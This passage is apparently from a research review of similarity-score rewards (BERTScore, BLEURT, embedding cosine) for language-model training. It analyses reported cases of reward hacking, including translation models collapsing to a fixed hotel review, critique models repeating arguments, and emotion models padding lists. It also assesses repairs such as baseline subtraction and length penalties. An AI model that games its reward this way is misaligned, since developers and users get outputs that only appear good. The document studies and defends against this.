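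For translations out of English, the team's version of BARTScore measured how probable the output was given the source sentence, without using the reference. The models collapsed there too, so basing a score on the input does not by itself stop a model from ignoring the input.

The team also tried a recall version of BARTScore, which measures how probable the reference is given the output. This produced universal suffixes, fixed strings that a model can add to a correct translation without lowering its score. Kaggle competitors had found by hand that appended text could raise a score, but here the added text resulted from training.

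### Why BERTScore did not collapse

BERTScore was stable in all six directions. When used as the reward, it rose by between 0.1% and 0.9% and peaked after 50 to 300 steps. The other scores mostly stayed level or improved slightly.

Part of the reason may be that the models were already good. A source sentence determines most of what its translation should mean, so a competent translator has little uncertainty to hedge against. Training also had little room to explore, because 12 beam-search outputs for one sentence tend to be small variations on the same translation. But these conditions are not enough to prevent a collapse, since BLEURT training began from the same model, drew its candidates in the same way, and still ended with the model producing hotel reviews.

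The shorter training does not explain the difference either. The team selected each model at its highest score, so this one was selected at 100 steps because BERTScore stopped improving early, not because the team ended the run before problems could appear.

The BLEURT-trained model's BERTScore fell below zero. Raw BERTScore values are rarely negative, so this was presumably the rescaled version, which would mean that the hotel reviews matched their references worse than random sentences do. Under token matching, a long, fixed review scores low when most of its words have no counterpart in the reference, so a model trained on BERTScore would have lost reward by moving towards such a review.

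BERTScore may still have universal outputs of its own. In the brain-decoding study, even "the the" had a high BERTScore. A good translation model's real translations probably score well above that, so switching to such outputs wouldn't raise its score, though it might raise a weak model's. Using BERTScore as a reward for open-ended answers also did some damage in Li and colleagues' comparison.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects failures by looking for disagreement between metrics, so it would miss a fault that all the metrics share. COMET and UniTE, another learned metric in the study, rose together in most translation directions, but both use the same underlying network. Amrhein and Sennrich found that selecting translations with COMET led to more wrong numbers. A model trained on COMET might also write more wrong numbers without much effect on the other scores.

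### BERTScore as a weak signal

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested BERTScore on a task with much more uncertainty. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, they trained models to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation, the internal vector that a language model has computed by the end of the text. The trained model can rarely recover everything in the text from that one vector.

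An example in the paper closely resembles the choice between a generic output and a specific guess. In the source text, Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. A model could write the vague "an award ceremony was held", or it could name the wrong host or date. If a similarity score encourages hedging, one would expect the vague version here.

The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs instead of from individual rewards. For each input, training raises the probability of a preferred output z⁺ relative to a rejected output z⁻. The loss compares the trained model π with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀:

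loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(z⁺)/π₀(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻)/π₀(z⁻)) ] )

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. A score such as BERTScore only determines which output is preferred.

For each text, the starting model wrote eight reconstructions. Zhao and colleagues paired the reconstructions with the highest and lowest BERTScores, and trained on about 18,000 such pairs. They also trained separate models on two rewards based on questions. A second language model received only the reconstruction and had to answer a question about the original text, either about its gist or about one detail. The same model then graded the answer against the original text. A vague answer was supposed to get zero.

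These are the results on 1,560 new texts:

| Training | BERTScore | Gist recovered | Detail recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| Pairs chosen by BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Pairs chosen by gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Pairs chosen by detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore pairs changed almost nothing, including BERTScore itself. The small falls in gist and detail are probably noise. When the team repeated its main training setup with five random seeds, the gains had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is larger than either fall. The model learned very little from the BERTScore preferences, so this is not a case of reward hacking. One possible reason is that the starting model had already learned to reproduce the source texts word by word, which leaves little to gain from a score based on matching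 tokens.

With the question-based rewards, gist recovery rose by more than 40% while BERTScore fell by 18%. If the gist score can be trusted, a developer who used BERTScore to choose between these models would have rejected the better one.

The gist score is open to some doubt because the same language models and prompts supplied both the rewards and the final evaluation. The model may partly have learned to write what this particular judge scores highly. The overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the source, which was measured without a judge on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.232 to 0.201 after training on gist questions. The drop in BERTScore may therefore reflect a loss of exact detail as well as a change in wording.

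None of these models converged on a template. Fewer than 1% of outputs were identical to the output for another text, and the share was 0.1% after training on BERTScore. This measure counts only exact copies, so it would not detect a template in which one word changes each time.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tried the cosine between whole-text embeddings as a reward, so their results can't confirm the prediction that it would push an uncertain model towards vague templates. That prediction still rests on the geometry and the contest results. Zhao's task would be a good test of it, because the uncertainty is real and the questions about gist and detail would show what a vague answer leaves out.

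### Outputs that grow instead of turning vague

A model can also raise a similarity score by writing too much. This is most likely when the score works like recall, which measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Adding material never lowers recall and may raise it, so a model that can't predict which points the reference makes scores best by including every point it might make.

The question-based rewards in Zhao's study are partly like this, because the language model answering the question only needs to find the answer somewhere in the text. Zhao's team trained its main system for several rounds on these rewards combined with one for matching names and numbers. In one configuration, the reconstructions became more useful for answering questions but less pleasant to read. Over four rounds, gist recovery rose from 0.346 to 0.625, the average output grew from 29 to 48 words,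 and the share of outputs in which at least half the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer failure. The team trained models to compare two answers to a prompt, critique each, and pick the better one. A guess is right half the time, so a model can pick correctly for bad reasons. The team therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled a human's. They used a language model, not an embedding, to extract the arguments from both critiques and judge how many matched.

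The team first tested several versions of this score on 49 critiques that people had marked as right or wrong. With the strongest judge comparing all the arguments, recall agreed with the human label most often, in 46 cases, compared with 42 for F1 and 39 for precision. But when the team trained on recall, the model learned to write too many critiques. The training reward rose while benchmark results got worse, though the paper gives no figures for either.

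This illustrates the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Recall tracked critique quality on outputs from models that had not been trained to maximise it, because those models made a limited number of points and matching many of the human's points was a sign of a good critique. Once the reward favoured long lists, matching many points was no longer a sign of quality.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also takes precision into account, and the results were better than those from training with the verdict alone. In longer runs, the model learned to raise the score another way, by repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long, and it picked the better answer less often, even though the critique reward counted only when the pick was correct.

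The paper does not explain why repetition raised the score, but it may have done so by increasing precision. Suppose a model makes one point that matches the human critique and three that do not. Its precision is 1/4. If it states the matching point nine times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 9/12 and recall stays the same. The team responded by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments, which fits this explanation. The longer runs also used a second model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed, so errors in that model may also have contributed.

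### Long lists of emotion words

For a similar reason, the model in *AffectGPT-R1* by Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learned to produce long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant. Its task is to list the emotions a person shows in a video, with no fixed vocabulary, and the reward compares its list with a human list. *AffectGPT-RL*, also by Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports the same behaviour, but the teams overlap and many of the numbers are identical, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

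The reward does not use embeddings. It looks up each word in a set of tables that merge different forms of a word, then synonyms, then related emotions. "Happier" and "joyful" both become "happy". If the model's list contains a distinct emotions after merging, the human list contains b, and m of them match, the score is

F1 = 2m / (a + b)

If the model adds a synonym of a word already in the list, merging removes it and the reward doesn't change. If the tables don't treat the new word as a synonym, adding it might raise the reward. The reward averages over five groupings of emotions, so two words can count as the same emotion in one grouping and as different emotions in another.

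Adding a new emotion is a gamble. If it matches with probability q, the expected score becomes 2(m + q)/(a + b + 1), which is higher than before when

q > m / (a + b) = F1 / 2

The extra word is therefore worth adding if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.68, a 35% chance is enough. If nothing in the list matches yet, any chance is enough. Unlike recall, F1 limits the length of the list, but the limit is loosest in the cases where the model performs worst.

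The long lists raised the score surprisingly little. The model with no limit on length scored 68.39 on a test of 532 videos. Three versions with different length penalties scored between 67.44 and 68.05, and the older AffectGPT, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 62.52. Most of the improvement over AffectGPT therefore remained when the lists were short. Redundant words can become more common even when they add very little reward, because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group. The papers don't report how long the lists became.

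The team also tested a similarity reward with no outside reference. It measured whether the emotions in the model's reasoning matched those in its final answer. A model can score well on this without using the video, by writing the same emotion in both places. Training on this reward alone lowered the test score from 62.52 to 57.55, the largest drop from any single reward. But rewarding only the correct output format also lowered it, to 59.22, so the fact that the similarity reward doesn't depend on the video probably explains only part of the drop.

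### A reward learned from clicks

Rewards that don't compare texts can be just as easy to exploit. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Alibaba's Qwen app that suggests edits to an image a user has just made. They trained a reward model without reference outputs, using about 164,000 pairs of suggestions. Each pair had one suggestion that a user clicked and one displayed above it that the user skipped.

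The team reports that this click score "alone is easy to exploit", because a model can score well with malformed, long or repetitive suggestions. So they added separate rewards for valid format, suitable length, closeness to the starting model's usual output, and variety among the suggestions for the same image.

Even with these additions, the share of suggestions that didn't fit the image rose from 3.0% before the click-based training to 3.7% after it, although expert ratings of the suggestions improved. These suggestions either relied on something that was not in the picture or asked for a change that the picture already showed. The reward model received the image as input, but its training data recorded only which suggestions people found appealing. A user can click on an attractive suggestion before finding out that it makes no sense for the picture.

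Access to the input was therefore not enough, because the training data must also penalise outputs that fit the input badly, and clicks did so only weakly. Zhang and colleagues found that 80.1% of users' real follow-up requests depended on what was in the image, so suggestions that would suit any image could meet only a minority of them.

The reward for variety would not prevent such suggestions either. It falls when the two most similar suggestions for an image are too close, as measured by the cosine similarity between their embeddings. It never compares suggestions for different images, so a fixed set of six suggestions, such as changing the lighting or the background, could get the full variety reward on every image.

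## Training runs in which a similarity reward helped

In at least three studies, researchers trained language models on the cosine between whole-text embeddings and reported success. In Plashchinsky's experiments, the reward is the sharpened cosine alone. The other two studies have more complicated rewards but better evidence, because the researchers also measured results with something other than the reward.

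### Five short tasks with GPT-2

Plashchinsky trained two sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to match a much stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, on five short tasks. The stronger model wrote one reference output per prompt in advance. GPT-2 sampled an output and received the sharpened cosine as its reward. Each run used PPO on 100,000 sampled outputs. In a second set of runs, the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

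| Task | Example | Average similarity reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | "hot" → "cold" | 0.7–0.8 |
| Copying a sentence | The same sentence | 0.6–0.8 |
| Naming a category | "tiger" → "animal" | 0.35–0.5 |
| Making a happy sentence sad | "I feel excited about today." → "I feel empty today." | About 0.4 |
| Mixing colours | "red + blue" → "purple" | Jumped, then rose slowly |

The right-or-wrong reward stayed near zero on all five tasks because GPT-2's output almost never matched the reference exactly. The average similarity reward rose, which supports the practical case for partial credit.

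It is less clear what the models learned, because the paper plots the average reward, the entropy of the model's outputs and how far the model drifted between updates, but not the share of right answers. Plashchinsky already had a program that checked answers for the runs that rewarded correctness, and he could have used it to measure the accuracy of the similarity-trained models. He did not keep the trained models, so anyone who wants to know their accuracy has to repeat the training with his published code.

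The share of exact matches cannot exceed the average reward, because an exact match scores 1 and no output scores below 0. The antonym model therefore matched the reference at most 70–80% of the time, and the category model at most 35–50%. The average reward does not set a minimum share, though. If no answer matched exactly but each had a cosine of 0.93 with its reference, the average reward would still be 0.75.

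The antonym result is still fairly good evidence of learning, since no fixed word is likely to average above 0.7 against the opposites of many different adjectives. Repeating the adjective in the prompt might score better than it should, because word vectors often place opposites close together. Plashchinsky does not report a score for that. A template is even less likely to explain the copying result, because the prompt contains the whole reference. But the copying model's entropy was high at the end of training. A model that copies exactly should put nearly all its probability on one word at each step, so this one may have been producing loose copies or adding text of its own.

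### A skill or a template

When the model was trained to make happy sentences sad, the reward jumped to about 0.4 early in training and stayed there, while entropy fell towards zero. Plashchinsky suggests that the model found "a family of negative rewrites" and kept using it.

The entropy in these plots measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. A value near zero means the model gives almost the same output each time it gets the same prompt. Entropy doesn't show whether outputs differ between prompts, so it would be low both for a model that rewrote each sentence properly and for one that always wrote "I feel sad today."

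A template is plausible here because the references are similar. The paper's examples are all short, first-person and unhappy, such as "I woke up feeling drained and tired." To average 0.4 after sharpening, a fixed sentence would need a typical cosine of about 0.8 with the references. That is high, but the best vague sentence in the Kaggle contest may have averaged nearly 0.86 with a different encoder.

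The model could also have earned a high reward by leaving the happy sentence mostly unchanged. "I feel confident about my future" shares most of its words with the reference "I feel unsure and scared about my future", and embeddings often change little when the meaning is reversed. A similarity reward is therefore an especially poor check on this task, which consists entirely of reversing the meaning.

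Plashchinsky doesn't report the number of distinct outputs across prompts, or how each output scores against the reference for a different prompt. Either measurement would help settle the question. He warns, however, that "generic or templated responses" can score well without meeting a task's requirements.

The comparison also uses a weak baseline. Plashchinsky did not try ordinary supervised fine-tuning on gpt-4o-mini's answers, which uses the same data and would be most developers' first choice. His results show that a graded reward beats one that is almost always zero, but a graded reward based on word overlap would probably do so too.

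### Tibetan translation and headlines

The Tibetan study does compare its method with supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues first briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 supervised examples so that it could write passable Tibetan. They then trained it with GRPO on either about 90,000 more translation pairs or about 15,000 more headlines. The main reward was the output's cosine similarity to the reference, with a cutoff and a script check as safeguards.

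They built the encoder for this purpose by training a network that already handled Tibetan to place each sentence close to its translation and away from the other sentences in the same batch. Pushing unrelated sentences apart should shorten the mean embedding, which would reduce the reward for a generic output. They checked the encoder on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of similarity before using it.

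Reinforcement learning improved the model on measures that were not part of the reward. BLEU for translation rose from 0.395 after supervised training to 0.452, and ROUGE-L for headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.253. Both measure word overlap, so these gains are evidence against the kind of collapse Yan and colleagues found with BLEURT.

Zhang's team then compared these models with ones that had supervised training on all the same data. GPT-5.2 judged the comparisons and could declare a tie.

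| Measure | Similarity reward | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: similarity to the reference | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: judge's preference | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Chinese reading test after translation training | 46.97 | 41.82 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: similarity to the reference | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: judge's preference | 51.2% | 35.1% |
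| Chinese reading test after headline training | 45.10 | 44.20 |

The study's best-known result is the 5.15-point lead on the Chinese reading test. The model was not trained for this test, which measures how much it retained of a skill it already had. On translation itself, supervised training did better on every measure, including the judge's preference.

It even scored higher on similarity than the model GRPO had trained to maximise it, so GRPO stopped well short of the available reward. This may partly explain why nothing went wrong, since light optimisation makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in the score. These runs do not show what longer or more aggressive training with the same reward would have done.

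Gentler training, rather than the reward, may also explain why the model kept its Chinese. The supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times higher and made three passes through the data instead of one, and gentler training usually causes less forgetting. There is some evidence against this explanation. The two translation models' predictions on Chinese text had drifted about equally far from the original model's (average KL divergence of 0.041 and 0.040), but the average loss on that text rose by 0.24 with the similarity reward and by 0.64 with supervised training.

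To separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm, the team would have needed to run GRPO with a different reward and repeat the reading test. They trained a model with BLEU in place of the cosine, but report only its similarity to the references, which was 0.638, against 0.716 for the model trained on the cosine. That comparison favours the cosine model because it was trained on the measure being compared.

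The result on headlines is more direct evidence of quality. If the judge compared all 621 test headlines, the percentages correspond to 318 wins and 218 losses, a gap too large to be chance. The judge's input included the article and the two headlines but not the reference, so closeness to the reference could not have influenced it directly. However, the judge is a language model, and the paper starts from the premise that language models handle Tibetan poorly, so the judge's preferences may be unreliable.

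Nobody checked whether the preferred headlines were vaguer. They shared fewer words with the references but were almost as close in embedding space, as one would expect of either good paraphrases or less detailed headlines. A judge that reads the article might detect missing detail, or it might rate a safe headline above a specific one that contains a mistake.

The team also fine-tuned both translation models on just 1,000 headlines. The model trained on the similarity reward then scored higher on similarity (0.569 against 0.546) and about the same on ROUGE-L (0.192 against 0.194). This is weak evidence that what it learned about Tibetan transfers better, because it led only on the measure it had already been trained on.

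### Learning from which answer is closer

*Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment* (Lins and Xu, 2025) reports a large improvement on a measure that gives vague answers no credit. The task was to answer questions from MS MARCO, a set of search queries with short answers and snippets from web pages. Llama 3 8B wrote three answers to each question, and an encoder scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the reference. Lins and Xu then paired the answers and marked the one closer to the reference, y⁺, as preferred over the other, y⁻.

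These pairs trained a reward model R, which reads the question x and an answer but not the reference. The loss is the standard one for preferences:

loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

PPO then trained Llama 3 to maximise R, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This design uses only the order of the cosines, which changes the break-even for hedging. Suppose a generic output is closer to the reference than a wrong guess but further away than a right one. A guess that is right with probability p is then closer than the generic output with probability p, so R should come to favour the generic output whenever p is below 0.5. In the dosing example, the break-even with plain cosine was 0.41. Sharpening lowered it there but has no effect here, because it does not change which of two answers is closer.

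In theory, this method encourages hedging more than a sharpened cosine does, but the results show no sign of it. Lins and Xu tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions it had not trained on, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

| TriviaQA, exact match | Without web snippets | With web snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 57.1% | 66.9% |
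| Supervised training | 1.2% | 53.3% |
| Similarity preferences | 59.6% | 77.4% |

An answer such as "a famous British scientist" would score zero on this test, so a model that had learned to be vague would have lost accuracy. Part of the gain may come from style, since training on short answers could teach a model to leave out words that spoil an exact match. Lins and Xu also report the best of five trials for each method, which favors methods with variable results. Neither point seems likely to explain all of the 10-point gain.

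The abstract's claim that the method beats supervised training by up to 50 times comes from the supervised model's 1.2% accuracy in the table. An accuracy that low suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected form, so the original Llama 3 is the more useful comparison. On MS MARCO itself, supervised training was slightly better, with a ROUGE-L of 39.5 against the method's 38.5 when the model had the snippets. The original model scored 24.7.

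Training helped much more when the model had snippets. Exact match on TriviaQA rose by 10.5 points with snippets and 2.5 without, and ROUGE-L on MS MARCO rose by 13.8 points with them and 3.3 without. A snippet often contains the answer, so the model gains little by hedging and has a good chance of being right when it commits to an answer. But MS MARCO supplies snippets with its training questions, so the model may simply have done best under the conditions it was trained in.

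### Film dialogue, with similarity as one reward of four

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* presents a 7-billion-parameter model that watches a film clip, describes it, reasons about it and then speaks the next line as one of the characters. The reference is a line from the film or one that a language model wrote for the same scene. Many other lines would suit the character equally well, so the task has far more acceptable responses than a question that comes with an answer.

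GRPO training combined four rewards:

- the BERTScore between the model's line and the reference line
- the similarity between the model's description and frames from the video, according to CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in the same space
- the increase in the probability that a frozen language model gives to the reference line after it reads the model's description and reasoning
- a reward for correct formatting

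A language-model judge rated the lines for visual accuracy, fit with the character and natural conversation. The fully trained model averaged 73.1 out of 100, compared with 69.2 for the original model and 69.8 for a version with only supervised training. On films and characters held out of training, it scored 72.7 and the original model scored 69.4. So training that includes a similarity reward can improve a model's performance on an open-ended task.

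The ablations provide little evidence that BERTScore helped. Without the probability reward, the model averaged 69.9, about the same as with supervised training alone, so BERTScore, CLIP and formatting together added almost nothing on their own. Without CLIP, the average was still 72.4. There was no run without BERTScore, so its own contribution is unknown.

Raising BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, with the other three weights at 1.0, lowered all three ratings and the average fell to 70.3. The paper attributes the drop to superficial matching, which it says is favoured when the final line has too much weight. That fits the prediction that an uncertain model will hedge, and the rating for natural conversation, which penalises templated lines, was among those that fell. But it is surprising that such a small change in weight would cancel most of the benefit of training. The main results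 come from a single run, and if the ablations do too, some of the drop may be random variation.

### Comparing with a reference without rewarding closeness

A reference can also be a standard to beat. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to hold emotionally supportive conversations, a task with no single right reply. One of their experiments used WorldPM, a reward model that scores the quality of a response and does not compute cosine similarity.

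WorldPM supplied the reward in two runs. In one, the reward was the raw score. Longer responses scored higher, and after about 3,000 samples the model's responses started growing until they hit the length limit. In the other run, the reward was the probability that the response was better than a fixed, high-quality reference response. The same problem appeared after about 4,000 samples, though the reward rose more smoothly before then.

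The team thinks this happens because the reference keeps the model exploring useful responses. Another likely reason is that the reward is a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Once a response clearly beats the reference, making it longer adds little reward, whereas a raw score can keep rising. Rounding the probability to a simple win or loss delayed the problem further, which fits the second reason.

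A delay of about 1,000 samples is a modest benefit, and changing the scorer helped more. The team trained its own judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before comparing a response with the reference, and training with that judge showed no sudden jump in reward. If the team had chosen a scorer by accuracy on a fixed test set, it would have chosen the wrong one. WorldPM picked the better response in 98.0% of test pairs and the team's judge in 93.3%, although the judge was counted correct only if it picked the better response with the pair in both orders.

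Echo-N1 also shows that training can go wrong when the reward does not depend on the input. The team trained two classifiers to tell human replies from machine-written ones, one with access to the conversation and one without. They had similar test accuracy, at 89% and 91%. When the classifier without the conversation supplied the reward, the model learned to write natural-sounding replies that did not follow logically from the conversation. A similarity reward partly guards against this because the reference was written for that conversation, but this helps little if many conversations have similar references.

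### How far the input settles the answer

In these studies, similarity rewards helped most when the input determined what the output should mean but not how it should be worded. The table compares each model before and after training, using measures other than the reward.

| Task | What the input leaves open | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with web snippets | Mostly wording | 66.9% → 77.4% exact match |
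| Trivia questions without snippets | The answer, unless the model knows it | 57.1% → 59.6% exact match |
| Tibetan translation | Mostly wording | 0.395 → 0.452 BLEU |
| Tibetan headlines | Wording and emphasis | 0.220 → 0.253 ROUGE-L |
| Film dialogue, without the probability reward | Most of the content | 69.8 → 69.9 judge's rating |

Plashchinsky's rewards show a similar ordering. They were highest for antonyms and copying, where the prompt nearly determines the reference, and lower for categories and sad sentences, where several answers would be acceptable. This is weaker evidence, because even a good answer scores below 1 if it differs from the reference. An open-ended task would therefore have a lower average reward even if the model did it well.

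The theory predicts this pattern, but the studies differ in models, encoders, amounts of data and measures, and none of them varied only the uncertainty. The experiment with trivia questions comes closest, but it changed the snippets only at test time.

The pattern also changes when the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning. In the Tibetan study, supervised fine-tuning did better on translation, where the input constrains the meaning most, while the similarity reward did better on headlines, as scored by the judge. A translation can be worded in different ways, but apparently not in enough ways for imitating the reference word by word to be a disadvantage. A similarity reward may therefore be most useful for tasks like headline writing, where the source supplies the facts and many different sentences could report them.

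## Tests of repairs

Each repair for a similarity reward addresses a particular failure. Stopping vague answers from earning reward doesn't correct a wrong dose, and checking numbers doesn't prevent padding. Researchers have tried several repairs in training runs, but the evidence for the first one below is a calculation.

### Subtracting the free score

A generic output scores well because it is fairly close to nearly every reference. To correct for this, a developer can set the reward to the output's similarity to its own reference minus its average similarity to the references for other cases.

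With this reward, an input-blind output averages exactly zero. Suppose there are N cases with references r₁ to r_N and mean embedding m, and the output has the same embedding u in every case. Its reward on case i is

u · r_i − u · (N·m − r_i)/(N − 1) = [N/(N − 1)] · u · (r_i − m)

The differences r_i − m add up to zero over the N cases, so the rewards do too, whatever u is. The same cancellation works for any score that compares an output with a reference, so the German hotel review that got high BLEURT scores would also have averaged zero.

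In the dosing example from the theory section, with a = 0.7 and four possible doses, the correction has this effect:

| Output | Plain cosine | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 1 | 0.51 |
| Wrong dose | 0.49 | −0.17 |
| Generic output | 0.70 | 0 |
| Break-even for a specific guess | 0.41 | 0.25 |

A break-even probability of 0.25 equals chance, so a model with any information about the dose gains by using it. For K equally likely answers, the break-even probability is 1/K for any value of a, so in this analysis an encoder with a long mean embedding no longer encourages hedging.

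A template fitted to the topic can still get some reward. Suppose the cases are divided equally among ten topics, each with many references, and two references have a cosine similarity of 0.6 if they share a topic and 0.3 if they don't. The template contains only what one topic's references have in common.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer, right topic | Topic template | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
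| Plain cosine | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Minus the average over all topics | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Minus the average over the same topic | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 |

The mismatched references a developer chooses determine which kind of vagueness goes unrewarded. References from the same topic are better if the model already recognises the topic.

The correction encourages guessing. With 100 equally likely doses, naming a dose scores higher on average than leaving it out if the chance of being right is above 1%, so a model would benefit from naming a dose that it rated 98% likely to be wrong. That may be fine for headlines, but a developer training a model to write prescriptions would have to add a separate penalty for errors. The correction also does little to separate correct answers from answers that mean the opposite. A near-copy of the reference with "not" added is about as similar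 to the mismatched references as a correct answer is, so subtracting that similarity leaves their scores almost equal.

GRPO also partly undoes the repair. Suppose a model picks one of the four doses at random, and a group contains seven such guesses and one generic output. The generic output's average advantage is 0.62 with plain cosine and still 0.31 with the corrected reward, even though its expected reward is now the same as a guess's. This remaining advantage comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and without that division it would average zero. In 13% of groups, all seven guesses are wrong, so the rewards lie close together and the division turns the generic output's small lead into an advantage of 2.6.

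A related reward ranks the references by their similarity to the output and gives credit only if the correct one ranks first. A fixed output always produces the same ranking, so it earns this reward in one case out of N, where N is the number of references. The task of matching brain recordings to audio clips was scored this way, and noise did no better than chance.

### Cutoffs and sharpening in practice

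In the Tibetan study, Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff at about the similarity the model had reached after its brief supervised training. They wanted the reward to refine adequate outputs instead of amplifying noise from poor ones. For translation, that similarity averaged 0.56, which as a cutoff would modestly lower the break-even in the dosing example, from 0.41 to 0.32. Their experiments vary the combination of rewards but not the cutoff, so they don't show how much the cutoff contributed. The evidence for sharpening is no better, since a fixed sentence still matched fine-tuned models when Kaggle cubed its scores.

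A cutoff can also turn the cosine into a yes-or-no grade. LlamaIndex, a library for building language-model applications, includes an answer grader with a default cutoff of 0.8. Frias tested it on his own pairs of texts, and it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Five other cutoffs in real use did little better. Across nine encoder configurations and two tasks, their median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of agreeing and disagreeing pairs classified correctly) was 0.525 and the best was 0.700, where 0.5 is chance. Half of his pairs are disagreements, many worded almost like the original, so a typical set of answers would probably be easier to grade.

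### Explicit checks on the output

A separate rule can enforce a requirement that the embedding barely registers. The script check in the Tibetan study gives an output 1 if it keeps to one language and 0 if it mixes them, and the total reward is

1.5 × rescaled similarity + 1.0 × script check

The paper calls the check a hard constraint, but adding the two terms makes it a trade-off. A mixed-language output still scores higher than a clean one if its rescaled similarity is higher by more than two thirds. Multiplying the terms would give every mixed-language output a score of zero.

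The check made a large difference in the one comparison that isolates it. With a reward that combined BLEU and the cosine, the translations' final similarity to the references was 0.23 without the check and 0.62 with it. Zhang and colleagues report that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without the check. They had added the check to prevent reward hacking, but exploiting the encoder would have raised the similarity, and 0.23 is far below the model's starting 0.56. This looks more like a breakdown in training. There was no run with the cosine alone, which would have been the clearest test.

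Adding more checks does not always help. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding suitable length, but this did not improve the translations and lowered the score on the Chinese reading test by about 2 points.

#### Names and numbers

Zhao and colleagues checked for errors that embeddings tend to miss. Their software extracts the proper nouns and numbers from the source text and the model's reconstruction, and the reward is the F1 overlap between the two sets. If the source has "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction has "Alice" and "London", the reward is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4.

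These are the results after one round of training, with the rewards weighted as shown:

| Reward | Gist recovered | Detail recovered | Name-and-number overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist questions only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Name-and-number overlap only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| 70% gist, 30% overlap | 0.344 | 0.400 | 0.228 |
| 15% gist, 15% detail, 70% overlap | 0.311 | 0.400 | 0.241 |

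Adding the overlap reward to the gist reward prevented most of the loss of names and numbers but slightly lowered the gist score. The overlap reward taught the model little new, since overlap rose by only 0.01 even when it was the only reward.

The check also failed to keep numbers accurate in unfamiliar text. The team tested a larger model, trained for four rounds on all three rewards, on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Training raised the score for recovering the main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51, but the share of cases with the patient's age correct to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%. The question-answering model also got the sex right 70% of the time with no text to read, so the reconstructions no longer helped it answer that question.

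Matching sets of words can't detect when two numbers are swapped. "Take 5 mg for 10 days" and "Take 10 mg for 5 days" contain the same numbers, so they would get a perfect overlap. The matching is also exact, so "five" doesn't match "5".

#### Length penalties

Lian and colleagues addressed padding by multiplying the reward for a list of emotions by a penalty. All three versions of the penalty equal 1 until the model's list has more words than the human list.

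| Penalty when o > y | Value for o = 6, y = 3 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(o − y + 1) | 0.25 | 67.44 |
| y/o | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| log(y)/log(o) | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 68.39 |

All three stopped the overlong lists, but the team rejected the first, the strictest, because the reward deteriorated during training.

These penalties also discourage correct additions. Suppose both lists have three words and two of them match, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Adding the missing third emotion as a fourth word raises the F1 to 0.86, but the y/o penalty lowers the reward to 0.64. The logarithmic penalty is the mildest in the table, but when the human list has only one word, it gives any longer list no reward because log(y) is zero.

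### Combining the score with other measures

Yan and colleagues tested two ways to stop the collapse that BLEURT had caused in English-to-German translation. In the first, they mixed the risk with log loss, the token-by-token loss of ordinary supervised training:

loss = λ · risk + (1 − λ) · log loss

As the share of log loss grew, the other metrics stopped falling. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics improved. Stopping the original training before it collapsed improved the learned metrics more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

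Log loss should also discourage hedging. If four doses are equally likely, a model minimises log loss by giving each a probability of 25%, so any output it samples names one dose. Giving probability to a compromise sentence that matches none of the references does not reduce the loss. But log loss also rewards matching the reference's exact wording, which a similarity reward is meant to avoid.

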